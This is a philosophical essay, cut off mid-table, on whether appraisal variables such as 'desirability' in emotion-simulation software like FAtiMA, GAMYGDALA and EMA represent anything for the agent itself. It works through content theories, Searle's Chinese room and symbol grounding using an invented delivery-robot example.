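# Whether hand-coded appraisal variables represent anything for the agent that uses them

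## Appraisal variables, mental content and higher-order theories

Some computer programs simulate emotion using *appraisal variables*, which are stored values that rate an event, action or object against an agent's goals, standards or tastes. An agent is any program, robot or living thing that selects its own actions. When a character in a training game loses an ally, for example, one of these values falls, and the character's face, speech and next move change accordingly. Programmers usually take the variables' names from psychology. *Desirability* rates an event by its effect on the agent's goals, and *blameworthiness* rates an agent's action by how far it violates a standard and how responsible that agent is for it.

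Suppose a variable called "desirability" drops to −0.8 when a character's ally dies. The program would run exactly the same if the programmer had called the variable "x17", so perhaps the number represents the death as bad only to people who read the code, and not to the program itself. This also matters for consciousness. According to higher-order theories, a prominent group, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Applying such a theory to a program therefore requires knowing whether the program represents anything at all.

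### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theory is the view in psychology that emotions arise from evaluating events against one's concerns, not from the events alone. Ortony, Clore and Collins illustrate this in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* with the World Cup final. Players and supporters on both sides see the same result, but one side is elated and the other devastated because they construe it differently.

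Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, trace the concept of appraisal to the psychologist Magda Arnold, who in 1960 used "appraisal" for what triggers an emotion and "action tendency" for what the emotion then disposes a person to do. Richard Lazarus later distinguished primary appraisal, which evaluates whether a situation helps or threatens one's goals, from secondary appraisal, which evaluates whether one can do anything about it. A hiker who hears a growl in the bushes judges that something may attack and also judges whether the car is close enough to reach. Lazarus put these judgements in no fixed order. Klaus Scherer proposed a sequence in which a person checks a stimulus for novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, fit with goals, the chances of coping, and finally compatibility with norms.

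Appraisal need not involve deliberate thought. In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that feeling often comes before cognition. His evidence included the finding that people come to prefer things they have seen before, even when they cannot remember seeing them. Lazarus replied that Zajonc had wrongly assumed cognition to be deliberate, rational and conscious. However, Hamilton (2014), in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, counts Lazarus (1991) among theorists who allow only conscious appraisal, which seems inconsistent with that reply. Ortony and colleagues hold that the representations behind an emotion may sometimes be available to consciousness, but see no reason to think they must be. So appraisal could in principle occur in a system that is not conscious of anything.

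### The OCC model and its use in software

Programmers who build appraisal into software usually start from the OCC account, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, who published it in 1988 and revised it in 2022. The account began with their objection that cognitive science, which in the early 1980s concentrated on knowledge representation and language processing, was ignoring emotion. Many theorists agreed that appraisal was central to emotion, but nobody had explained in much detail how it worked.

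In the OCC model, people evaluate events against goals (representations of desired states of the world), actions against standards (criteria, often moral ones, for judging behaviour), and objects against tastes (standing likes and dislikes). They judge events as desirable or undesirable, actions as praiseworthy or blameworthy, and objects as appealing or unappealing. The emotion types follow from these ratings and from what the person is attending to. Distress is a reaction to an undesirable event, and shame is a reaction to one's own blameworthy action. Anger combines an undesirable event with someone else's blameworthy action. Several types can arise together, as in an example from Adam and colleagues. You and a friend apply for the same job, you believe your CV is better, and your friend gets the job by exaggerating a little. On the OCC account, you might feel disappointed, happy for your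 friend and reproachful at once. The 1988 edition distinguished 22 emotion types, and the 2022 edition has 24.

In the theory, goals, standards and tastes are by definition *representations*. That is harmless when the theory is about people, since few doubt that people represent things. But programmers who applied these terms to software also assumed that the software represents things, and that assumption needs an argument.

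Ortony, Clore and Collins aimed from the start to make their model of emotion precise enough for computational use. Gratch and Marsella (2022, *There and Back Again*) credit its specific rules with giving computer scientists a clear way to model emotion. Adam and colleagues compared it with rivals such as Lazarus's theory and preferred it partly because its finite set of variables was simple to implement and seemed sufficient for current applications.

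OCC is a theory of cognitive structures, and Ortony and colleagues do not try to specify the mechanisms that lead someone to see a situation one way and not another. Biology and upbringing provide these in a person, but somebody has to build them by hand in a program. Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck (2008), in *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence*, call OCC the standard model for synthesising emotion, but point out that the designer must supply the character's goals, standards and attitudes, because a new character knows even less than a newborn baby. One method they describe is a table of every event, action and object the character might meet, with the emotions that each one affects. The entries are *authored values*, which a programmer wrote in advance for a type of event. More elaborate systems produce *computed values*, which the agent works out from its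 own stored goals, beliefs and plans.

Ortony, Clore and Collins (OCC) had fairly modest hopes for machines. In 1988 they wanted an account that could serve an AI system able to "reason about emotion", and reasoning about an emotion is different from having one. A program might correctly infer that a widow is grieving without grieving itself. In the 2022 preface, Ortony and colleagues describe robots with a rudimentary capacity to recognise, understand and respond to emotional states, but these are the states of the humans the robots deal with. Their preferred definitions also include a feeling, which an appraisal variable doesn't supply. In place of "joy", they write of a positive feeling about a desirable event. A program with a desirability variable has at best the part about the event being desirable.

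In print, system builders have also been careful about attributing emotions to their agents. *The Affective Reasoner* (Elliott, 1992) describes an early OCC system in which simulated taxi drivers react to events and to one another with emotions from 24 categories. Elliott writes that the agents "have" emotions, in quotation marks, and models only the cognitive side of emotion, not the biology. *Computational Modeling of Emotion* (Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues, 2013) uses the same quotation marks and explains that an artificial agent "has" an emotion if it has an internal state whose causal role mimics the role of that emotion in humans. The paper does not claim that existing agents feel anything.

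That caution about feeling seems right to me, but it doesn't address whether the states with the right causal role are *about* anything.

### Content and error

A state has *content* when it represents something as being a certain way. Its content determines its correctness conditions, which are how the world would have to be for the state to be correct. For example, when the needle of a fuel gauge points to the half mark, the gauge represents the tank as half full. The reading is correct if the tank is half full and incorrect otherwise. If the float in the tank sticks and the needle stays at half as the tank empties, the gauge misrepresents the tank.

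Misrepresentation is the hard part for any theory of content. A workable theory has to explain why the position of a fuel gauge's needle represents the fuel level and not the float or the current in the wire, and it has to allow the needle to be wrong. If the needle represented whatever makes it point where it does, then, because a stuck float can also make it point to half, that reading would mean "half full or float stuck". It would then be correct even when the tank was empty.

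Human appraisals can be wrong. Ortony and colleagues use the example of Othello, who cares enormously about Desdemona's love and fidelity and mistakenly construes Cassio's presumed actions as a threat to them. His jealousy fits this construal, so the error is in the construal rather than the emotion.

The gauge's needle is about fuel because engineers built it to show the fuel level and drivers read it that way. Philosophers call this *derived content*, content that a state has only because someone interprets it or assigns it a meaning. Printed words and map symbols have it too. *Original content* does not depend on an outside interpreter. The standard example is a belief. A driver's belief that there is enough petrol to get home is about the petrol whether or not anyone else interprets it. Derived content is still real, since a stuck gauge really is wrong about the fuel level, but this is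 an error for the driver and not for the gauge.

As with a fuel gauge, a person chose what an appraisal variable should stand for. But like a belief, the variable doesn't need an observer, because other parts of the program read its value and act on it. This use alone doesn't settle whether the variable represents anything for the agent. The computer in a modern car also reads the fuel signal, to estimate how far the car can go, and few people would say the car has beliefs about petrol.

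In a variation on an example from Bartneck and colleagues, a user gives a character a bunch of bananas, and the character's program rates the gift as desirable because food serves its goal of staying alive. The programmer later removes the character's need for food but forgets to change the rating. The programmer would call the old rating a bug. A theory of content should give us a way to determine, without relying on the programmer's judgment, whether the rating is also a mistake by the character about what is good for it.

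### Content without feeling

Whether a state has content is a separate question from whether anyone feels it. Philosophers use the word *qualia* for the subjective qualities of experience. Kind's *Qualia* (2026) gives the examples of what it is like to stub a toe or sip freshly brewed coffee. The philosopher John Searle, whose account Adam and colleagues adopt, holds that a person can have an unconscious state that is about something, and can be conscious of a diffuse anxiety that is about nothing in particular. Ortony, Norman and Revelle similarly hold that emotions have cognitive content and feelings do not, and that feelings are therefore components of emotions.

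Some philosophers argue that a machine could have emotions without feelings. Vaidya (2025), in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, argues that a machine with general intelligence could be angry, because anger consists of certain judgements and requires no particular feeling or bodily profile. Hamilton reaches a similar conclusion about Kismet and Leonardo, two expressive robots from MIT, arguing that they attribute value to things based on their own needs and goals and act accordingly.

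If Vaidya and Hamilton are both right that feeling is dispensable, more depends on representation. Vaidya's argument helps only a machine that really judges, and Hamilton's helps only a machine that really attributes value. Both conditions are in doubt when the supposed judgment or value is a number in a table. Hamilton responds to Searle's doubt that computers can represent anything by pointing out that neurons are as mechanical as programs. A sympathetic reader might accept that this defeats the argument that mechanism rules out representation, but it doesn't tell us which mechanical states represent something.

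### The higher-order claim

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself, in a suitable way, as being in that state. The philosopher David Rosenthal is probably their best-known proponent. A *first-order state*, such as fear of a dog, is about something other than the system's own mental states. A *higher-order state*, such as the thought that I am afraid, represents the system as being in some mental state. On this view, if I were afraid but did not represent myself as afraid, my fear would be unconscious, though it might still quicken my pulse and make me take another street.

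Reisenzein and colleagues list self-awareness of emotions among the effects that programmers can model, but they disclaim any felt experience. A higher-order theorist cannot separate the two so easily. Suppose a program sets a flag named "I am distressed" whenever desirability falls below some threshold. If the agent really has a state of distress, and the flag really represents the agent as being in that state, then a few lines of code meet much of what a higher-order theory requires.

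Most people will suspect a mistake, and the desirability value is an obvious place to look for it. If the value has only derived content, it is no more a mental state than the position of a gauge needle is, and the flag merely tracks a number. Original content might not be enough to make the value a mental state either, but without it there is little reason to call it one. The flag may also have only derived content, since a programmer chose its name too. Theorists also disagree about what happens when a higher-order state has no corresponding first-order state.

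Whether an appraisal variable represents anything for the agent depends on what gives a state original content, and philosophers have developed three families of criteria. On teleosemantic theories, content depends on a state's *proper function*, the effect for which selection, learning or design put it there. On consumer-based theories, content is roughly the condition that must hold for the state's *consumer*, the process that reads it and acts on it, to succeed in its job. On use-based theories, content depends on the state's role in the agent's reasoning and successful action. These criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same line of code. If a programmer writes a desirability value for a clear purpose but forgets to connect it to anything, the variable has a designed purpose but no consumer and no role in what the agent does.

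## How an agent computes desirability and blameworthiness, and what reads them

FAtiMA, GAMYGDALA and EMA, which researchers use to simulate emotion in game characters, virtual humans and robots, differ in how much of an appraisal a person carries out before the agent meets the event. In FAtiMA, an author can write down how desirable a type of event is. GAMYGDALA calculates desirability by multiplying two numbers that a game developer supplies. EMA calculates it from a stored plan and the probabilities and utilities attached to that plan. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants or wants to avoid a state of the world.

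### Writing the value into a rule

FAtiMA began in 2005 as the software behind a game that helps children deal with bullying. *FAtiMA Toolkit* (Mascarenhas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2021) describes its current form, a set of open-source tools for game developers and roboticists. A developer gives each character a list of appraisal rules. Each rule specifies a type of event, a target, numerical values for some appraisal variables, and conditions that the character's beliefs must meet.

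When an event arrives, the program looks for a rule that matches it, checks the rule's conditions against the character's beliefs, and takes the values from the rule. Authors have "full control" of these values. The program then turns them into emotions using the OCC definitions. Positive desirability produces joy in proportion to the value, as long as the result exceeds the character's threshold for joy.

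If an author sets the desirability of being insulted to −7, that value is plainly authored, because the character doesn't need to have a goal that an insult would frustrate.

An author can also leave a blank in the rule for the program to fill from the character's beliefs. In one of the toolkit's examples, the desirability of a smile equals the character's rapport with whoever smiled. If Sam believes that his rapport with John is 5, then John's smile gets a desirability of 5, and the value changes if Sam's belief does. This value is computed only in a weak sense, because Sam has no goal that the smile advances and the author simply decided that desirability should equal rapport.

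FAtiMA characters do have goals, each with a significance from 0 to 10 and a likelihood from 0 to 1, but these mostly affect emotions other than joy and distress. For example, a rise in the likelihood of surviving from 0.2 to 0.8 produces relief, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.5 produces fear. Joy and distress depend on desirability, which a rule can set without mentioning any goal. An author could therefore mistakenly write a character that feels joy at an event that ruins its only goal, and the program would run without reporting an error. An older version of FAtiMA, available on SourceForge, has a component that models needs such as energy and uses them to activate goals.

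### Multiplying a goal by an annotation

Popescu, Broekens and van Someren (2013), in *GAMYGDALA*, wanted something between writing an emotion for every event and building a character that reasons about events. The developer gives each character some goals, each with a utility from −1 to 1. The developer also annotates game events with their *congruence*, a number from −1 to 1 for how far the event blocks or helps a goal. The engine then calculates:

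desirability = congruence × utility

A knight, for example, has the goal "princess die" with a utility of −1 because he wants to prevent it. A monster's attack on the princess has a congruence of 0.8 with that goal, so its desirability for the knight is −0.8. A monster that wants the princess dead has a utility of 1 for the same goal, so the same annotation gives +0.8. The developer annotates the attack once and doesn't have to decide how each character should evaluate it.

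The engine also tracks how likely each goal is to come true, and uses the change in that likelihood to set the strength of the emotion:

goal likelihood = (congruence × likelihood of the event + 1) / 2

intensity = |desirability × change in goal likelihood|

In another of the paper's examples, a villager dreads the destruction of the village, which has a utility of −0.9. A report that monsters surround the village, with a likelihood of 0.6, brings the likelihood of destruction to 0.8. The engine treats the starting value as 0, so the villager gets a fear of 0.72. When the monsters leave, the game sends the same report again with a likelihood of 0. The likelihood of destruction falls to 0.5, and the villager gets joy and relief of 0.27 each. (By the paper's own conditions, a fall this small should produce hope instead.)

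The desirability is −0.9 both when the character learns that the village is surrounded and when the character gets the good news that it no longer is. GAMYGDALA is designed to compute desirability only from congruence and utility, so the value measures how desirable it is for the village to be surrounded.

It is also unclear whose goals these are. Popescu and colleagues explain that developers define the goals for the emotion engine, and that it doesn't matter whether the rest of the game uses them. They give a ghost in Pac-Man the goals of catching Pac-Man, with a utility of 0.6, and avoiding being eaten, with a utility of −1 for being eaten. But the ghost's movement code can stay the same. If the developer deleted both goals, the ghost would still chase Pac-Man, unless someone had connected its emotions to its movements. In TU Delft's documentation of the source code, creating a goal requires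 little more than the character's name, a name for the goal and a utility.

### Deriving the value from a plan

EMA, short for "emotion and adaptation", requires much more machinery. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) gives the agent a *causal interpretation*, a record of past events, the current state of the world and possible future actions. The record includes what causes what, who intends what, how probable each outcome is and how much the agent wants it. A fast appraisal process runs constantly over this record and rates everything in it that matters to the agent.

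*Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) gives the rules of an earlier version. The program considers every state whose utility is above 1 or below −1. If an action in the plan would bring the state about, the program records a desirability equal to the state's utility, along with the probability that the action will succeed. If something threatens the state, it makes a separate record with the sign of the utility reversed and the probability of the threat. An agent can therefore have both hope and fear about one goal, whereas an ordinary expected-utility calculation would average the two records into a single value.

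The probability of a threatened goal is:

P(goal) = P(establisher) × [1 − P(threat)] + P(repair) × P(threat)

Here the establisher is whatever the agent is counting on to achieve the goal, and repair means finding another way if the threat materialises.

EMA can also assign utility to things that nobody rated in advance. A subgoal gets utility from the final goals it serves, in proportion to how much achieving it would raise their probability. A hard step that everything else depends on therefore gets much more utility than an easy one, so a setback there produces a strong emotion.

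Marsella and Gratch tested EMA on an unplanned event in their lab. A pigeon flew in through the window while they were filming actors. One actor backed away and raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, then relaxed and seemed concerned for it, all within 2.6 seconds. In the reconstruction, being injured has a large negative utility. Once the agent expects the bird to attack, injury becomes a possible outcome. The bird is too close to hit, so the agent has little control over the outcome, and EMA labels the state fear. Stepping back gives the agent room to swing, so its control rises and the label changes to anger, even though injury remains just as undesirable.

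Marsella and Gratch still supplied much of this by hand. They chose the utilities and wrote down what each action requires and causes. Because EMA couldn't infer what the bird intended, they also added a special rule that put the attack into the agent's expectations. At the end, when the bird got hurt, the model wrongly produced anger, where the video suggests something closer to sympathy.

The character with the bananas, whose programmer removed only its need for food, is a useful test of how far a value is really computed. A fixed FAtiMA rule would still rate the gift as desirable. In GAMYGDALA, the annotation would remain, but there would be no desirability because there would be no goal to multiply it by. EMA would also stop rating the bananas as desirable, but it could do so again if a new plan required them to bribe a guard. A GAMYGDALA developer would have to write a new annotation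 for that.

### What happens to the number

Few parts of a FAtiMA character read desirability directly. Desirability produces an emotion, which decays over time and shifts the character's mood, a number between −10 and 10. Authors can use both in the character's decision rules, including those for facial expressions. Mascarenhas and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent whose mood sets how many moves ahead it searches, so it plays better in a good mood.

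Aylett and Louchart (2008), in *If I were you*, describe a version of FAtiMA that appraises possible actions before the character takes one. It then selects the action with the greatest emotional impact, because this makes for better drama. A strongly negative appraisal could therefore count in favour of an action. This may benefit the story, but it is hard to see how it would benefit the character.

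GAMYGDALA leaves all of this to the game developer. Popescu and colleagues built soldiers that flee when their fear passes a threshold. High arousal, which the engine derives from the emotions, adds random errors to their choice of route and worsens their aim. In a role-playing game, a villager's gratitude could add a line of dialogue or open a new quest.

In EMA, appraisals lead to responses that change the record the appraisals were computed from. Marsella and Gratch call these responses coping strategies, following Lazarus. If the agent has some control over a bad outcome, it tends to plan, look for more information or ask for help. If it has little control, it may run away or give up the goal. It may also revise its beliefs and desires, by judging the bad outcome less likely (wishful thinking), caring less about the goal (distancing) or blaming someone else. The appraisal variables drive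 these responses directly. Labels such as "fear" are mainly a convenience, for example in choosing a facial expression.

In FAtiMA and GAMYGDALA, the code that generates emotions usually reads desirability directly, while planning or dialogue is a step or two further downstream. This matters if what reads a variable determines its content.

### Who is to blame

These systems make little use of standards, although blameworthiness is supposed to rate an action against one. In the 2004 rules for EMA, an agent is blameworthy if it is responsible for something undesirable, so a rival who wins a contract fairly would be blameworthy. GAMYGDALA has no norms, and a character becomes angry whenever another character causes an undesirable event. FAtiMA has a variable for how praiseworthy an action is by the agent's social norms, with negative values for blame, but the value comes from a rule that an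 author wrote.

*Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) gives a much fuller account of responsibility. It builds on work by the psychologists Shaver and Weiner on how ordinary people assign blame. The judgment of responsibility depends on whether the agent caused the outcome, could foresee it, intended it, and acted without coercion.

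The main example comes from a military training simulation. A lieutenant, played by a trainee, orders a sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. The sergeant objects that this would split the force and suggests sending one squad instead. The lieutenant repeats the order, and the sergeant reluctantly passes it on to a squad leader, Lopez, who carries it out.

The program judges the split from the sergeant's point of view. It starts with Lopez, whose action directly caused the split. Lopez accepted an order from a superior, and there is no sign that Lopez wanted to do it, so the program infers coercion and moves up to the sergeant. The sergeant objected before obeying, which is stronger evidence of coercion, so the program moves up to the lieutenant. Nobody coerced the lieutenant. The lieutenant also rejected the one-squad option, so the program infers that the lieutenant intended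 to split the force.

That last step looks shaky. The lieutenant may have thought that two squads would be more help, and accepted the split as a cost.

Responsibility is high if the agent intended the outcome, low if the agent didn't, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The program multiplies the degree of responsibility by the utility of the outcome to get the strength of the blame. Foreseeability affects blame only through intention, because an agent who intends an action to bring about an outcome must know that the action would do so.

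Mao and Gratch compared the model with the judgments of 48 people, who read versions of a story about a company chairman and a vice president. The model's conclusions about what each character knew, intended or was forced to do agreed fairly well with people's answers, with an average kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In one version, the chairman knows that a new program will harm the environment but cares only about profit. The model treats the harm as an unintended side effect, but 10 of the 30 people who read that version thought the chairman intended it. Those 30 people rated his blame at 5.63 out of 6 on average, although Mao and Gratch's rule assigns only low responsibility for an unintended outcome. Perhaps foreseeing a harm matters more to people than the rule allows. The model also leaves out excuses and justifications.

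Other researchers measure responsibility numerically. Mao and Gratch describe Chockler and Halpern's proposal that an agent's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each person who voted for the winner has responsibility 1. If the result is 11–0, five other votes would have to change before the outcome depended on any one voter, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a measure for agents that get in one another's way, such as automated vehicles, and uses it to assess past behaviour and guide decisions.

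### A delivery robot in a blocked corridor

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A robot is taking a parcel to a hospital ward. It values arrival at 10 and puts its chance of arriving at 0.9. Then its sensor reports that another robot has stopped across the corridor, and its estimate falls to 0.3:

desirability = 10 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −6

The other robot has broken a rule against stopping in corridors, and the delivery robot stores the severity of that violation as 0.8. A laundry trolley just behind the other robot would have blocked the way in any case. One thing would therefore have to change before the blockage depended on the other robot, and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives it a responsibility of 1/2:

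blameworthiness = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

When desirability falls below −5, the robot's planner looks for another route and its screen shows a worried face.

Neither GAMYGDALA nor EMA would store −6 as the desirability of this event. Suppose a GAMYGDALA developer sets the utility of arrival to 1, the congruence of the blockage to −1 and the likelihood of the report to 0.4. The chance of arrival is then 0.3, as in the example, but desirability is −1, the lowest value on the scale. The closest counterpart to −6 is the intensity, which is 0.6 and has no minus sign. In EMA, if the blockage is certain and the robot has a 0.3 chance of finding another way, the chance of arrival is again 0.3. Desirability would be −10, the full value of what is threatened, and the 0.3 would be stored separately as the robot's ability to cope.

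So "desirability" can mean how much is at stake, or how much the agent's prospects have changed. Nobody could tell which from the name.

### What −6 might represent

Even with the formula settled, there are at least four candidates for the content of −6:

- The chance reading: the event lowered the chance of arrival.
- The estimate reading: my estimate of that chance fell.
- The harm reading: this is bad for me.
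- The command reading: do something about this.

On the chance and estimate readings, the number's size reflects both the size of the fall and the value of arrival. On the harm reading, it represents how bad things are, and on the command reading, it represents how urgently the robot should respond. The English sentences only approximate these contents, since a robot could have a state with one of these contents without having the word "me" or any other word.

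The readings are difficult to tell apart until something goes wrong. When everything works, the corridor really is blocked, the estimate really has fallen, and the robot looks for another route.

If the corridor is empty and a smear on the sensor produced the report, the robot still computes −6, looks worried and searches for another route.

On the chance reading, −6 is wrong, because nothing blocked the corridor and the robot's chance of arriving would still have been 0.9 if it had carried on. The robot may now take a longer route and run down its battery, which would lower its chance of arriving. But its own reaction would have caused that drop, so −6 would still be wrong about the supposed blockage.

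On the estimate reading, −6 is correct because the robot's estimate did fall from 0.9 to 0.3. It would be wrong only if the program made an internal error. For example, if the estimate had already fallen to 0.5 before the report, but the program subtracted from an out-of-date 0.9, the correct figure would be −2.

One objection is that this makes it too hard for an appraisal to be wrong about the world. Othello is wrong about Cassio and Desdemona, not about his own suspicions. But if his error lies in how he construes events and not in his jealousy, a defender of the estimate reading could likewise say that the robot's mistake is its belief about the corridor, and that the appraisal accurately registers how that belief affects the robot's prospects.

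On the harm reading, whether −6 is correct depends on what "this" refers to. If it refers to the blockage, −6 is wrong because there is no blockage. But −6 might be wrong even when the sensor works. The hospital wants the parcel to arrive, but a failed delivery may not harm the robot. If it doesn't, every negative appraisal of a late parcel is false.

If −6 is read as a command, it is neither true nor false. "Shut the window" is pointless when the window is already shut, but it isn't false. The robot likewise obeys the command when it looks for another route, even though it doesn't need one. Anyone who calls this a mistake has to explain what makes a command mistaken, perhaps by appeal to what such commands are for. A state could also both describe and command, in which case the faulty sensor might make it false as a description even though the robot carried it out as a command.

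EMA's coping strategies bring out further differences between the readings. Suppose the corridor really is blocked, and the robot engages in wishful thinking by raising its estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 with no new evidence. The desirability becomes 10 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −3. This is correct on the estimate reading, but if the true chance is still 0.3, it understates the problem on the chance reading. Alternatively, the robot could keep its estimate at 0.3 and distance itself from the goal by halving the value of arrival to 5, which also gives −3. A defender of the harm reading then has to decide whether the blockage has become less bad for the robot or the robot has just stopped registering how bad it is.

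Blameworthiness can be wrong in more ways than desirability because it concerns a particular agent. With the smeared sensor, the appraising agent assigns a blameworthiness of 0.4 to a robot that isn't there. If the sensor had detected a real robot but misread its number, the appraising agent would have blamed an innocent robot, even though the violation, its severity and the degree of responsibility were all correct.

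EMA drops an appraisal when the information behind it disappears, so dropping one doesn't show that the program has corrected an error. If someone wipes the sensor and the corridor shows up as clear, EMA drops its appraisal of the blockage, which looks like correcting an error. But it also drops the appraisal when a real obstacle drives away, even though that appraisal wasn't an error.

EMA, as Marsella and Gratch describe it in 2009, can't distinguish a false alarm from an obstacle that has moved. It assumes that the agent observes the present state of the world perfectly, so after someone wiped the sensor, it would record an unexpected change in the corridor. FAtiMA and GAMYGDALA let an agent hold a belief with less than full certainty, but being unsure about a blockage is different from finding out that there never was one. A programmer could add a record of past sensor faults and have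 the agent reconsider its old appraisals. Without something like that, the robot can't tell the two cases apart, though an engineer who checks the sensor can.

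## The objection that the labels mean something only to the designer

Reading −6 as a chance, an estimate, a harm or a command assumes that the number represents something for the robot. A sceptic can object that perhaps all the meaning belongs to the programmer, who wrote the formula, typed in the 10 and the −5, and called the result "desirability". This objection can rest on quite different arguments, some of which prove less than they seem to.

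### Renaming the variable

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" given to programs and data structures. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his view that using such names is "a major source of simple-mindedness". McDermott warned that researchers who do this may mislead a lot of people, including themselves. He advised them to call the program's main loop "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

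Suppose the delivery robot's engineers take this advice and rename desirability G0034, the value of arrival G0035, the estimated chance of arrival G0036, and the worried face picture 4. A new engineer can no longer guess what G0034 is for, or find it by searching the code for "desirability". Nothing in the code now suggests a connection with the OCC model or gives a reason to expect G0034 to work as desirability does in people.

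The robot behaves as before. G0034 still falls to −6 when the sensor reports a blockage, the planner still looks for another route, the screen still shows picture 4, and a smear on the sensor still causes a needless detour. The four interpretations of −6 are also as plausible as before, because none of them depended on the name.

Renaming a variable shows that its name contributes nothing to its content, but not that the variable has no content. If neuroscientists renamed every cell in the visual cortex, people would still see exactly as they do now.

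G0034 could also pass McDermott's test. Someone who studies the renamed code might reasonably conclude that it implements part of an appraisal. They might even learn more than they could have from the old name, because the formula shows that this robot stores a change in its prospects, not how much is at stake.

Mitchell extends the complaint to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, and journalists then write headlines saying that computers are better than humans at "reading". The same caution applies to Mao and Gratch's comparison of their model with human judgments. That comparison is evidence about the quality of the rules, but the model could match people's judgments perfectly without blaming anyone.

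### A clerk inside the robot

John Searle's Chinese room argument applies to a program whatever its parts are called. Searle made the argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in response to some researchers' claim that Roger Schank's story-understanding programs literally understood stories. Given a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

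Searle imagines he is locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English for matching one batch to the other by the shapes of the characters. People outside pass in a third batch, with further rules that tell him which shapes to pass back. Without telling him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either. In his terms, the computer has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (meaning), and any meaning it appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users.

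A version for the delivery robot would put a clerk in a cabinet inside it. The clerk receives slips of paper with the numbers 10, 0.9 and 0.3, subtracts and multiplies, compares the result with −5, and pulls a lever. The clerk doesn't know that there is a corridor or a parcel, let alone that anything has gone wrong.

According to the *systems reply*, the clerk is only one part of the robot, and the robot as a whole appraises the blockage. Searle answers that the man in the room could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also argues that the systems reply would make too many things count as cognitive, because at some level of description a stomach processes information too.

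The memorising argument isn't very convincing as an argument about representation. It assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no system inside that person can either. But people judge depth partly using tiny differences between the images in their two eyes. Most of them don't know what those differences are, yet it seems reasonable to say that their visual system represents them. If so, −6 could represent something in the robot even if the clerk doesn't know what it represents. Searle's worry about stomachs is harder to dismiss, because anyone who credits the robot with representations has to explain why a stomach has none.

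The *robot reply* is to connect the program to a camera and motors. Searle responds that some of the symbols the man in the Chinese room receives would then come from the camera, and some he sends out would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know it. Searle also points out that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world.

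A defender of the delivery robot doesn't need to claim that the formula represents a blocked corridor when it is printed on paper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply to causal theories of reference, according to which a symbol's reference depends on its causal connections. If such a theory is correct, the slips can refer to something even if the clerk doesn't know where they come from.

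The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies Searle's broader target as functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of its causal role, not the material it is made of. Reisenzein and colleagues' definition of "having" an emotion depends on that role. If Searle is right, however, a state in emotion software could play the role perfectly and still not be about anything.

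Searle thinks that brains produce meaning through their causal powers, and that a man-made machine with equivalent powers would produce it too. But he doesn't identify these powers, and he compares the question of what else might have them to whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry. This makes it hard to tell from his view whether a particular robot has them.

### Looking up a symbol

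Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the meaning of a program's symbols could belong to the program itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish this from Searle's question about understanding, which he leaves unexplained. Harnad's question is how symbols could be meaningful whether or not the system understands anything, which makes it the more useful one to ask about an appraisal variable.

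Harnad illustrates the problem with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each word leads only to more Chinese words. Codebreakers sometimes manage something similar with ancient languages, but they already speak another language and know a lot about the world. A program made only of symbols is more like someone trying to learn a *first* language from the dictionary.

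The robot's renamed code has the same problem. It defines G0034 as G0035 multiplied by the change in G0036. The code calculates G0036 from other stored numbers, and G0035 is just 10. Someone could follow all of these definitions without finding out that they concern a corridor.

Harnad thinks the obvious response, attaching a sensor, makes the problem sound much easier than it is, because a camera produces only images, and something has to distinguish blocked corridors from shadows, open doors and people walking past.

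He proposes two kinds of non-symbolic representation to do this. *Iconic representations* are internal copies of what reaches the senses, and a system can compare them to tell two inputs apart. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything they might be confused with. Once the system can detect horses this way, "horse" can name what it detects. The system can then combine names into descriptions, such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes".

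A detector that distinguishes blocked corridors from clear ones could ground "blocked" for the robot. "Undesirable" is harder to ground this way because undesirable events don't look alike. Defining it through other symbols, as "lowers the chance of something valued", would still leave "valued" to be grounded, and no detector picks out valued things by their appearance either.

### The same numbers in a trading program

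Another argument is that the robot's calculation could be about something else. Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, illustrates the general idea with an adding machine. Pressing certain buttons physically causes a certain display. The machine adds because an interpretation maps the button presses onto a pair of numbers and the display onto their sum.

The delivery robot's numbers also fit a trading program and a program that monitors a water tank:

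| In the code | Delivery robot | Trading program | Water tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Value of arrival | Profit if a merger goes ahead, in thousands of dollars | Floor area in square metres |
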